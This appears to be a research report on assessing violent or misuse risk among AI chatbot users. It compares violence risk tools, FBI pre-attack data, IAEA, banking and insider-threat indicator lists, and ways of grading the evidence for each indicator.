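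The assessor rates each factor twice, once for whether the problem is present (no, possibly or partly, yes) and once for its relevance, meaning how much it contributes to this person's risk of violence (low, moderate, high). The assessor can omit either rating if there isn't enough information. For example, a man may have lost five jobs and only ever been violent at home when drunk. His employment and substance use problems are both present, and a total score would count them equally, but employment is probably of low relevance and substance use of high relevance.

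The assessor then explains why this person might be violent and writes scenarios of what he might do, to whom and in what circumstances. In one scenario, the man starts drinking after a separation and attacks his former partner. In another, he gets into a fight with the friend he is staying with. Keeping him away from his former partner would not protect the friend, but help with his drinking might protect both. Writing the scenarios down makes this obvious before anyone chooses a plan.

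The assessor finishes by giving three separate ratings, each low, moderate or high. The first covers future violence and how much priority the case needs, the second covers the risk of serious physical harm, and the third covers the risk of imminent violence. The man might be a high priority overall but a low imminent risk while he is sober. The assessor also records a date for reassessing him, since a rating based on recent behaviour soon goes out of date.

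Of these steps, researchers have least tested the ones that distinguish the method from an ordinary checklist. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reviewed 206 papers. Of the 191 studies of version 2, 92% relied on the sum of the item scores, so they mostly tested the HCR-20 as if it were a statistical scale. Of the 21 studies of version 3, 18 examined the presence ratings and none examined the scenarios or the management plans.

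### TRAP-18

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, for assessing people who might carry out an ideologically motivated attack alone. It separates eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear close to an attack, from ten longer-standing characteristics. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions drawn from the TRAP-18 manual.

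| Warning behaviour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, with a decline in social life or work |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, as akin to earlier attackers or as the agent of a cause |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, usually to test whether one can do it |
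| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target, usually in the final weeks, days or hours |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target |
| Last resort | A belief that violence is the only choice left and must happen now |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or the police beforehand |

Fixation and identification are easy to confuse. A user who asks about the same mass murderer every night may be fixated on him. The concern grows if the user starts describing himself as the murderer's successor, which suggests identification.

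"Energy burst" refers to activity in the physical world, so it is easy to misread from a distance. Acklin and colleagues note that a person's online activity usually falls at this stage, because he has started encrypting his messages or is too busy preparing.

The ten characteristics are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist or other group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form lasting sexual relationships, mental disorder, creativity in planning an attack, and past criminal violence. A person with the first characteristic has usually suffered a loss and a humiliation that he blames on someone, and has connected them with the suffering of a group, often one whose hardships he has not shared. Anger alone does not qualify. "Changes in thinking and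 emotion" means that the person becomes more absolute, preaching rather than arguing and feeling contempt rather than anger.

Assessors code each item as present, absent or unknown. One warning behaviour is enough to call for active management of the case, while a person with only the longer-standing characteristics needs monitoring. Counting items would make little sense because some exclude each other. For example, a man with a long record of planned violence has no need to test himself, so he will rarely show novel aggression. TRAP-18 is meant to help assessors decide who should get attention first, not to predict who will attack.

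Two assessors can disagree even when the definitions are precise. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Acklin and colleagues cite a 2015 study of terrorists in Europe that found an average kappa of about 0.90. They also cite a 2023 study of American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority over them, that found values of only 0.20 to 0.63 on a related measure. In their own study of a single case, which they used mainly to try out ChatGPT as a rater, two trained people agreed on all eight warning behaviours but reached a kappa of 0.58 on the characteristics. For instance, they disagreed about whether the man, who had married four times, had failed to form lasting relationships.

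Acklin and colleagues describe TRAP-18 as reliable and valid, but Meloy, one of the paper's four authors, owns the tool and earns money from it. The paper doesn't report how many people with a warning behaviour went on to attack, or how many without one did. An AI company would need both figures to estimate a user's risk with the tool.

### How accurate the tools are

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later violent scored higher than a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The median AUC of the violence tools that Fazel and colleagues reviewed was 0.72.

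An AUC doesn't tell an assessor how worried to be about one person. For that, Fazel and colleagues' other figures are more useful. Assessors had put 92% of the people who were later violent in the moderate or high groups, but they had also put 64% of the people who were not violent there. The likelihood ratio for a moderate or high rating is therefore

0.92 / 0.64, or about 1.4.

Violence risk assessment tools are better at identifying people who are probably safe than people who are probably dangerous. In the typical sample, 32% of people were later violent. Among those rated moderate or high risk, the median was 41%, only about nine percentage points higher. A low rating was more informative, because 91% of the people who received one were not violent.

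The same likelihood ratio would barely help identify dangerous chatbot users. If one user in 10,000 were dangerous, a moderate or high rating would raise the probability that a user is dangerous to about one in 7,000.

A "high risk" rating alone does not correspond to a fixed probability of violence. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* (Singh, Fazel and colleagues, 2014) found that on average 54.8% of people rated high risk were violent over about the next four and a half years, but the figure ranged from 0% to 100% across samples, and from 33% to 76% in the middle half of them. One reason is that the base rate differed from place to place. For every extra percentage point of violence among people not rated high risk, the odds of violence among those rated high risk rose by 7%. A company that adopted the HCR-20 therefore could not assume that 55% of its high-risk users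 would be violent.

The most recent of these reviews is more critical of the underlying research. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, examined 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. They estimated an AUC of 0.69 for version 2 of the HCR-20 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.72), but found too few suitable studies of version 3 to pool. They rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. Only one study checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 20% of people with an estimated risk of 20% go on to be violent.

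The ten historical factors of the HCR-20, used without the other ten, had an AUC of 0.72 (0.65 to 0.79). The recent and future factors thus added no visible accuracy, which is some evidence against giving recent behaviour extra weight. However, that estimate comes from three studies, and most of the research in the review counted new offences recorded over periods of up to 16 years. Recent conduct may well be the best guide to what a person will do in the next week, even if their history is the best guide to the next decade. These studies can't settle that, because few of them looked at periods as short as weeks or months.

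The three reviews give similar accuracy figures, but they are not independent. Seena Fazel worked on all of them, and the two older reviews searched the same years for studies of the same nine tools.

### What attackers did beforehand

Research on attackers starts with people known to have carried out an attack. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, written for the FBI, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) reviewed police files on 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. They left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated.

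| Finding | Share of shooters |
|---|---|
| Planned for a week or more, where the length of planning was known | 77% |
| Leaked an intent to commit violence | 56% |
| Threatened or confronted a target beforehand, among the 40 who had one | 55% |
| Had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide | 48% |
| Had an adult conviction, among those aged 18 or over | 35% |
| Had a confirmed diagnosis of mental illness | 25% |

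Other people had noticed an average of 4.7 worrying behaviours per shooter. Someone reported worrying behaviour to the police in 41% of cases, but no bystander reported leakage to them. Earlier US Secret Service research on assassins and school attackers also found that most had planned their attacks, that few had threatened their targets directly and that there was no useful profile of an attacker.

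As with the banned hacking accounts, figures for attackers alone can't give a likelihood ratio, because a behavior common among attackers may be just as common among everyone else. The FBI study included hardly any comparisons with other people, and Silver and colleagues warn against treating its findings as a checklist or as predictors of violence.

Suicidal thinking is one of the few signs for which they offer a comparison. At least 21 of the 63 shooters, or 33%, had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the year before the attack, while about 4% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. The likelihood ratio is high, at roughly 33/4, or 8, but attacks are so rare that very few people with suicidal thoughts commit one. About 10 million American adults have such thoughts each year, and in 2017, a record year at the time, there were 30 active shootings. Even if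 a suicidal person had carried out every one of them, there would have been one attacker for about every 330,000 adults with such thoughts. Suicidal thinking is therefore a very poor reason to suspect someone of planning a massacre, though it is a very good reason to offer them help.

Mental illness may not distinguish attackers from other people. The FBI confirmed a diagnosis for 25% of the shooters, while Silver and colleagues cite an estimate that 46% of American adults have a diagnosable mental illness at some point in their lives. The two figures measure different things, and the FBI couldn't determine whether another 37% of the shooters had been diagnosed. But these figures give a reviewer no reason to be more suspicious of a user who mentions a diagnosis.

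The absence of a warning sign can also mislead. In 65% of all cases, the shooter made no threat to a target. Those who did nearly always made it in person, and only three made one in writing or electronically. People noticed worrying behaviour online in 16% of cases. The study ends in 2013, so that share would probably be higher today, but these findings suggest that much of the evidence about a dangerous user may never reach the company whose chatbot he uses.

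### What carries over to AI accounts

The practice of defining each item should carry over most easily. If one reviewer takes "fixation" to mean a hundred messages about a past attacker and another takes it to mean a user whose life is deteriorating, their ratings can't be compared. But the definitions would need some rewriting. Leakage requires a third party, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as one. The FBI study included private journals among the places where leakage can occur, so a company that followed it would count a message to a chatbot as leakage, while one that followed TRAP-18 might not.

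A company can also separate recent behaviour from history, as both tools do. Two accounts may contain the same number of worrying messages, but if one user bought a gun last week and the other wrote violent stories three years ago, only the first needs attention today. The case for this separation rests mostly on common sense for now, because the historical factors performed so well without the others.

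Both tools allow for missing information, which is probably the feature account reviewers need most. *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* (2026) argues for taking such ratings seriously in institutions where staff can at least meet the young person. A reviewer of chat logs will usually know much less. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a user who has never mentioned his living situation will look the same as one whose living situation is fine.

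The HCR-20's separate final ratings would also be useful. OpenAI's test for a referral requires a risk that is both imminent and credible, so a case can fail on either criterion. Rating imminence separately and setting a date to review the case again would keep a credible threat with no obvious timetable from being forgotten after a ban.

Nobody appears to have tested these tools on AI accounts, so we don't know how accurate they would be there. TRAP-18 ideally draws on interviews with the person and people who know him, and on official records. A company usually has none of these. It has text, some of it fiction, and Mother Jones points out that text can give only a partial picture of someone's behaviour and circumstances. Half of the definition of fixation is a decline in work or social life, which a reviewer can't rate unless the user mentions it.

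The people studied also differ from a company's users. The accuracy figures come mainly from psychiatric patients and offenders, and in Ogonah and colleagues' review 88% were men and every study took place in a high-income country. In a typical violence study, about a third of the sample were later violent, often in ways far less serious than a mass shooting. TRAP-18 was developed from research and casework on terrorists, and its rules suit people who have already raised concern. If a company applied its one-warning-behaviour rule to every user, anyone who typed that he was going to kill his brother would need active management, including many people who were only annoyed.

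Chat logs might also give threat assessors evidence they have seldom had before an attack. In nearly half its cases, the FBI could not establish how long the attacker had been planning, partly because much of the planning took place in the attacker's head or in journals and computer files that others saw only afterwards. Some users now do part of that thinking in conversation with a chatbot. A plan typed over several weeks would be pathway behaviour under TRAP-18, and a reviewer could read it before the attack. The existing samples of patients, prisoners and known attackers can't show how often attackers leave such a record, or how often harmless people write something that looks just like one.

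## Indicator lists in nuclear inspection, banking and insider-threat work

Nuclear inspectors, banks and employers often start with a mass of lawful activity and have to work out which parts deserve a closer look. Their position is closer to an AI company's than that of a violence risk assessor, who usually starts with someone who has already caused concern. All three have used lists of indicators for decades, and AI companies could learn from the ways those lists have gone wrong.

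### The IAEA's Physical Model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In the late 1990s its safeguards department drafted the Physical Model, a reference work on the steps a country could take to turn uranium ore into material for a bomb. *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* (Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues, 2013) lists separate volumes for steps such as mining, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. Each volume covers the possible processes under headings that include specially designed equipment, dual-use equipment, materials, research and waste products, and ends with tables of indicators.

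IAEA staff and consultants grade each indicator as strong, medium or weak. According to *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021), the grade reflects how specific the indicator is to one step. Only the safeguards department can read the Physical Model, so its grades aren't public. The grades below are illustrations, using well-known items connected with gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

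| Item | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A finished centrifuge designed to enrich uranium | Strong | It has hardly any other use |
| A filament winding machine | Medium | It can make centrifuge parts from carbon fibre, but factories also use it for ordinary products |
| Uranium hexafluoride | Weak | Several enrichment processes and other steps involve it |

Uranium hexafluoride may be a weak indicator of any one step, but Reed and Feldman note that an inspector would always want to know about it. They propose rating an item's relevance to nuclear work separately from its specificity. They would also rate how necessary the item is. A country without carbon fibre, for example, could still be building centrifuges, because it could make the rotors from a very strong steel instead.

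Renda, Kim and colleagues, in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, define the grades differently: a strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. A carbon-fibre rotor designed for a centrifuge fits none of these grades. It is practically sufficient evidence of centrifuge work, but it isn't necessary, because the rotor could have been steel. A single grade can't express that finding such a rotor should worry an inspector a great deal while not finding one should reassure them very little.

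### How inspectors combine indicators

Teams called State Evaluation Groups assess each country as a whole. They first check whether the type and scale of activity they see match what the country has declared. Suppose a country that has declared no enrichment imports a filament winding machine. The most likely explanation is ordinary manufacturing. If analysts then find uranium hexafluoride that the country cannot account for, and notice that its centrifuge researchers have stopped publishing, an innocent explanation must account for all three findings. Analysts can use the Physical Model to identify what else an enrichment programme would need, and look for those things in trade records, scientific papers and satellite images.

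The group also works out which routes to bomb material are open to the country. Renda and colleagues describe four stages: gathering information on the country's nuclear capabilities, mapping the technically plausible routes, judging whether the country could carry out each step, and estimating how long each route would take. A route is plausible if it could yield one "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for a bomb, within five years. The group therefore uses indicators to help judge each route and does not add them up.

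An indicator can be missing even when the activity it points to is under way, because a country can buy through several intermediaries, hide a plant inside another secure site or invent a cover story. Some indicators are also only expected in certain phases of operation. A filament winding machine makes parts for centrifuges, so it wouldn't normally stand on the floor of a working enrichment plant, and an inspector learns almost nothing from not seeing one there. For this reason, Reed and Feldman want the indicators in the Physical Model graded by phase.

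AI companies could borrow the practice of comparing what someone declares with what they do. Most users never tell a company what their work is, so the company can't compare their requests with it. But programmes that verify security professionals and biologists could ask applicants for a short description of their planned work. If a laboratory approved for vaccine research then asked for help with unrelated toxins, the mismatch would be an indicator of possible misuse.

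The comparison is limited because physics constrains the route to a bomb far more than anything constrains the route to a shooting or a phishing attack. The IAEA also has far fewer subjects and far more access to them. Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the number of countries as 190, and those countries have accepted inspection, whereas an AI company has millions of users and can't visit them. No one appears to have published a test of whether the IAEA's strong indicators separate secret programmes from innocent ones better than its weak indicators do. Such a test would be hard because there have been so few secret programmes.

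### From a red flag to a suspicious-activity report

Banks, by contrast, have an enormous number of cases. Money launderers disguise the proceeds of crime as lawful income, and regulators publish lists of red flags to help banks spot them. A standard American example is a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, the level above which a bank must file a routine report. A restaurant might make such deposits because it takes in that much each weekend. According to the manual American bank examiners use, a red flag is not by itself evidence of crime and should lead to closer scrutiny.

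Software usually raises the first alert. An analyst compares the transactions with the customer's history and stated business, then either closes the alert with an explanation or opens a case. In a case, an investigator looks at linked accounts and may ask the customer about the money. If the activity still has no reasonable explanation, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, and the law forbids it to tell the customer about the report. Government investigators can then search reports from many banks together. This helps because a launderer may use several banks so that none of them sees the whole scheme.

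FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2023 put the number of suspicious-activity reports at about 4.6 million. How many of them prove useful depends on the measure. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In a year, the banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or 4% of the alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all 640,000 reports,

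640,000 × 0.04 = 25,600 follow-ups, or one for every 625 alerts.

The institute has an interest in lighter rules, and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank, so the true rate of use is probably higher. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities in the European Union investigated about 10% of reports further. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, although that figure also covers routine reports of large cash transactions.

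These findings are compatible because most investigators can find the database useful even if most of its reports never help anyone, just as people find a phone book useful even though they call very few of the numbers in it. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of reports that lead to a conviction.

### Defensive reporting

Banks file many weak reports partly because a missed case can cost them so much more than an unnecessary report. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its American money-laundering controls. Filing one more report costs a few hours of staff time at most. A simple model shows what this does to a bank's threshold. Let p be the probability that staying silent about a transaction will lead to a fine, F the size of the fine and c the cost of filing. A bank that only wants to minimise its costs will report whenever

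p × F > c, which is the same as p > c / F.

If a report costs a bank $100 and the fine for not filing one is $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a one in 1,000 chance of getting it fined. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold drops to one in 100,000, and the bank reports many transactions that it thinks are almost certainly innocent.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) develops the idea further with a model in which the authorities rely on banks to tell them which transactions deserve attention. Very high fines push banks to report transactions that are less and less suspicious. In the extreme case, a bank reports every transaction, and its reports no longer help the authorities decide which ones to investigate. Takáts finds American data consistent with the model's predictions and suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A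 fee for reporting threats of violence would be hard to defend, because it might discourage a company from reporting a real threat.

An AI company that faces lawsuits over an attack it failed to report has a similar incentive. OpenAI makes roughly 200 referrals a quarter, few enough for the police to read each one, so defensive reporting may not be a problem yet, though the number alone can't show whether it is. One lesson from banking is to ask the police what became of each report and tell the reviewers, who otherwise can't learn which of their suspicions were worth passing on. A regulator could also penalise a company that has no sound process, but not one that followed such a process and still missed a case.

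Over-reporting by AI companies would do more direct harm to innocent people than the same amount of over-reporting by banks. A bank's suspicious-activity report usually goes into a database and the customer may never hear of it, although some banks also close the accounts of customers they have reported. An AI company's violence referral may lead police to visit someone's home.

### Weighting insider-threat indicators

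An insider threat is someone who could misuse the access that an organisation has given them, such as an engineer who steals designs before joining a competitor. The psychologist Frank Greitzer and his colleagues have built SOFIT (Sociotechnical and Organizational Factors for Insider Threat), a hierarchy of more than 300 indicators. It covers both individual factors, such as breaking security rules, poor performance or money trouble, and organisational ones, such as bad management, excessive workloads or careless security. Including the employer is sensible because bad management can cause resentment and careless security makes theft easier.

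A simple count would treat all these indicators alike. An employee who often arrives late, complains about his pay and skipped a training course would have three indicators, and one who copied confidential files to a personal drive at midnight would have one, but most security officers would look at the second employee first. SOFIT therefore weights indicators by how much concern experts said each should cause. Grouping the indicators also helps prevent double counting. Lateness, absence and missed deadlines may all come from one sick child, so they shouldn't count as three independent reasons for suspicion.

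*Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, 2019) tested several models for combining the indicators by comparing their results with experts' judgements of risk. Some indicators contributed more than others to the experts' judgements, and models that used SOFIT's grouping of indicators predicted those judgements better.

The test shows that a formula can imitate experts, but not that the experts are right, because nobody checked the scores against which employees later stole or sabotaged anything. If experts overrate odd working hours, a model trained to agree with them will do the same and still look accurate. Guru and colleagues' study of banned hacking accounts had a related weakness because it used its own risk score as the outcome. For AI misuse, expert weights are a reasonable starting point when there are too few known cases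 to calculate better ones, provided the checklist labels them as opinion and someone later compares them with what users did.

An employer may also have years of records showing how an employee normally behaves, and a manager can ask the employee what is wrong and perhaps fix it. A reviewer at an AI company who is looking at a month-old account has little earlier behavior to compare with and nobody to ask.

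### MITRE's indicators for AI and biotechnology

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, made an early attempt to apply indicator lists to AI. Its report for the US intelligence community, *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), lists developments that might call for a new assessment of the risk. They include wider use of benchtop machines that make DNA, chatbots that provide an easy interface to specialised biology software, laboratories that customers can run remotely, and states with the necessary resources taking the lead in AI.

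These are indicators of a trend, and none would help a reviewer decide about a particular user. They are also ungraded, so an analyst can't tell from the list whether remote laboratories are more worrying than DNA machines, or how many of the developments should prompt action. One entry includes a figure, over 90% accuracy for software that predicts how proteins fold or bind, but doesn't name the test, so two analysts could disagree about whether it had already been reached. "Easier access" to agents and equipment is even vaguer.

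LaLonde and colleagues call the list non-comprehensive. Elsewhere in the report, they propose something closer to an assessment tool, in which experts with different backgrounds answer a fixed set of questions about each AI biology tool, such as who can use it, how much skill it takes, how accurate it is, and whether it connects directly to laboratory equipment. The answers would at least be comparable between tools, though the questions have no weights either.

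Their advice to repeat the analysis at least once a year has held up well. At the time, OpenAI rated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models as low. Seventeen months later, as a precaution, it was treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. An analyst still relying on the 2024 assessment would have missed the change.

No graded or updated version of MITRE's list seems to have appeared in public. Later work looks for signs in how people use chatbots. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) observes that intelligence agencies have traditionally watched for physical signs, such as unusual purchases of ingredients or suspicious laboratory activity, but that some early research now happens in conversations they can't easily see. Alexe suggests that companies look for clusters of toxin-related questions in one session, repeated attempts to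 get round safeguards and increasingly operational requests. Companies would record these events under pseudonyms and review them when they reached set thresholds, so staff wouldn't need to read every transcript.

Alexe's main case is a plot in India that police disrupted in November 2025. A doctor allegedly tried to make a toxin in his flat but had not managed to isolate it. A private firm assessed that he had used search engines and at least one public chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers. The plot also involved a makeshift laboratory, smuggled weapons and reconnaissance of targets, so the older physical signs were still detectable.

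Alexe also tested a chatbot by posing as a crime writer and asking how a virus might spread. It gave her information broadly in line with the published science, but no usable instructions. Her session might well have set off the kind of alert she recommends. She does not estimate how often students, novelists and researchers would set off such alerts.

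## Grading the evidence for an indicator

The IAEA and SOFIT grade indicators by expert opinion, and MITRE's list has no grades. An assessor can't tell from these lists how good the evidence for an entry is. Medicine, climate science and military intelligence have worked on that problem for decades, and four of their methods are useful for indicators of AI misuse.

| Method | Field | What people grade with it |
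|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Medicine | How certain the evidence is about one effect on one outcome |
| Bradford Hill's viewpoints | Public health | Whether one thing probably causes another |
| The climate panel's grid | Climate science | How much evidence a finding has, and how far it agrees |
| The Admiralty code | Intelligence | How reliable a source is, and how credible its report |

### GRADE

More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A reviewer rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*).

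Randomised trials start with a high rating. Other studies of treatments normally start with a low rating, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. The reviewer then looks for five problems and usually lowers the rating by one level for each one found, or by two if the problem is very serious.

| Reason to lower the grade | Meaning | Example from AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
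| Risk of bias | The way researchers ran the study could have pushed the result one way | Participants guess how much a model helped them |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | One trial finds uplift and a similar one finds none |
| Indirectness | The people, tools or outcomes differ from those in question | Researchers test students, but the decision concerns virologists |
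| Imprecision | There are too few people or events for a clear answer | Four people succeed in one group and five in the other |
| Publication bias | Researchers or sponsors hold back unwelcome results | A company describes only the cases it caught |

Three things can raise a grade. The first is a large effect. In observational studies, cyclists who wore helmets had about a third the odds of a head injury of cyclists who didn't. The second is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the suspected cause goes with more of the effect. The third is a bias that should have made the effect look smaller. Studies found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals even though their patients were probably less ill, so the true difference may be larger than the studies found.

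In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a simplified version that keeps only the large effect and the gradient. They suggest considering an upgrade of one level for a risk ratio above 2 and two levels for a ratio above 5, provided the studies have no other serious problem. They also warn that a gradient can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

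A GRADE rating applies to a claim, and the same research can support one claim well and another badly. A review of compression stockings on long flights found high-certainty evidence that they prevent symptomless blood clots. It found only low-certainty evidence that they reduce swelling, because researchers had used an unvalidated scale and had not blinded the measurements. Similarly, one laboratory trial could be good evidence about whether novices can grow cells and poor evidence about whether they could make a weapon.

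Misuse indicators resemble prognostic factors, the characteristics doctors use to predict how a patient will do, more than they resemble treatments. *Judging the quality of evidence in reviews of prognostic factor research* (Huguet, Hayden and colleagues, 2013) adapts GRADE for this kind of research. Evidence from studies that set out to confirm a particular factor starts with a high quality rating. Evidence from exploratory studies, which look through many factors for any that correlate with the outcome, starts at moderate because these studies produce more false positives. Huguet and colleagues also recommend assuming publication bias until researchers have tested a factor repeatedly.

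*Predictors of Health-Related Quality of Life After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, a review of heart surgery patients, explains that under newer guidance, observational evidence about a prognostic factor starts with a grade of high, because following people over time is the proper way to study prognosis. The reviewers lowered the grade for factors supported only by studies that measured everything at one point in time, since those studies can't show whether the factor came before the outcome.

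Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned hacking accounts is a snapshot, so it would not count as prognostic evidence under the rules of Huguet and colleagues, who accept only studies that follow people over time.

### Hill on strength and consistency

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) considers when an association, such as one between a factory dust and an illness, probably means that one causes the other. He lists nine viewpoints, with strength first and consistency second.

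He measures strength by a ratio. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 non-smoking doctors and 2.27 in every 1,000 who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. The difference is only 2.2 deaths per 1,000, but the ratio is

2.27 / 0.07, or about 32.

If another habit were the real cause of lung cancer in heavy smokers, almost all of them would have to share it, and somebody would probably have noticed. A death-rate ratio of 2 is much easier to explain by another cause. Hill still recommends using the difference in death rates to estimate how many extra people will die. An assessor of misuse indicators likewise needs both the likelihood ratio and the base rate.

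In judging consistency, Hill gives more weight to similar results when they come from different methods, because repeating a flawed study can repeat its error. He gives the example of researchers asking patients in hospital for ulcer or hernia operations about recent crises at home. A man whose wife left him last week still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia repair. The ulcer patients will therefore report more recent crises even if crises have nothing to do with ulcers, and every repeat of the study would give the same wrong answer. The evidence on smoking came from different methods, with 29 studies that looked back at patients' habits and seven that followed people forward.

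Studies of banned accounts have the ulcer problem whenever a sign, such as hiding one's location, is itself a reason for a ban.

But Hill doesn't always require repetition. At a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 men died of lung cancer in ten years, when ordinary death rates predicted one. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the same rates predicted a fraction of one. People could conclude that the work was dangerous without studying a second refinery, because the difference was huge and the ordinary death rates were known. Nobody has published how often any misuse indicator appears among harmless users.

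Hill wrote about causes, and an indicator need not cause anything. He also rejected hard-and-fast rules of evidence. Grading from fixed starting levels goes against that advice, but it lets a second grader see exactly where they disagree with the first.

### The climate panel's grid

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments, and hundreds of scientists have to describe their uncertainty in the same terms. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them one scale for evidence (limited, medium or robust) and another for agreement (low, medium or high). The scientists combine the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence. SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* lists probabilities as a separate measure, for findings whose uncertainty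 scientists can quantify.

The corners of the grid show why a single scale loses information.

| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Several threat assessors think chatbots speed up violent planning, but their cases are confidential | 36 studies link smoking with lung cancer |
| Low agreement | Two small pilots point in opposite directions | Many large trials of one drug disagree |

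The grid shows that the threat assessors' shared opinion has little public evidence behind it. On a scale that measured only agreement, the same opinion could look impressive. The method's weakness is that authors largely decide for themselves what counts as robust, so two teams could put the same finding in different places on the grid.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence officers often have to grade a single report from one person rather than a study. The Admiralty code, which NATO also uses, grades the source with a letter and the report with a number. *Admiralty Scale* lists the labels.

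| Source | Report |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Instructions posted by ETURWG, a research group on uncertainty, require officers to judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its report, because even an honest informant can pass on a false rumour. F and 6 come last on their scales but aren't the worst ratings. A 5 means the report contradicts what officers already know, while a 6 means they have nothing to compare it with.

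Much of what the public knows about violent chatbot users comes from single reports like these. The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account saw a credible threat. They have a reason to stress this claim, so a C seems fair for the source. The claim itself might rate a 2, because it fits a Wall Street Journal report that some staff wanted to contact the police. It doesn't rate a 1, because both accounts may come from the same employees, and *Intelligence source and information reliability* reserves that rating for claims confirmed by independent sources.

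### A procedure for one indicator

The following procedure takes its levels from GRADE and its handling of single reports from the Admiralty code. Like Hill, it emphasizes the use of different methods, and like the climate panel, it treats agreement separately.

1. State the claim and the unit it concerns. "Naming a target is a bad sign" is too vague to grade. A better version is "Among accounts flagged for violent content, users who name a real target are more likely than the others to attack someone within a year."
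2. List the studies, including any that found nothing, and trace each one to the place its data came from. Give single reports an Admiralty rating.
3. Rate strength by how well the indicator separates dangerous from harmless cases, how well designed the studies are, and how close their outcomes are to real harm.
4. Rate consistency by how far independent sources agree.
5. Write down the reason for every level added or removed.
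6. Assign high, moderate, low or very low, or record that there are no studies.

For separation, a likelihood ratio above 5 is large, one from 2 to 5 is moderate, and one below 2 is weak. These cut-offs come from the risk ratios in GRADE, and they are stricter when an assessor applies them to likelihood ratios. Suppose half of dangerous users and 10% of harmless ones show a sign, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If dangerous users are rare, someone with the sign is about 5 times as likely to be dangerous as the average user, and someone without it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times as likely. The risk ratio is therefore

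5 / 0.56, or about 9.

The stricter standard is reasonable where a mistake could send the police to somebody's home.

The study design determines the starting level.

| Starting level | Design |
|---|---|
| High | A trial with a control group, or a study that followed people and recorded who did harm |
| Moderate | A comparison of known dangerous cases with known harmless ones |
| Low | Dangerous cases only, or a snapshot without known outcomes |
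| No studies | Opinions, anecdotes, or cases whose danger nobody has established |

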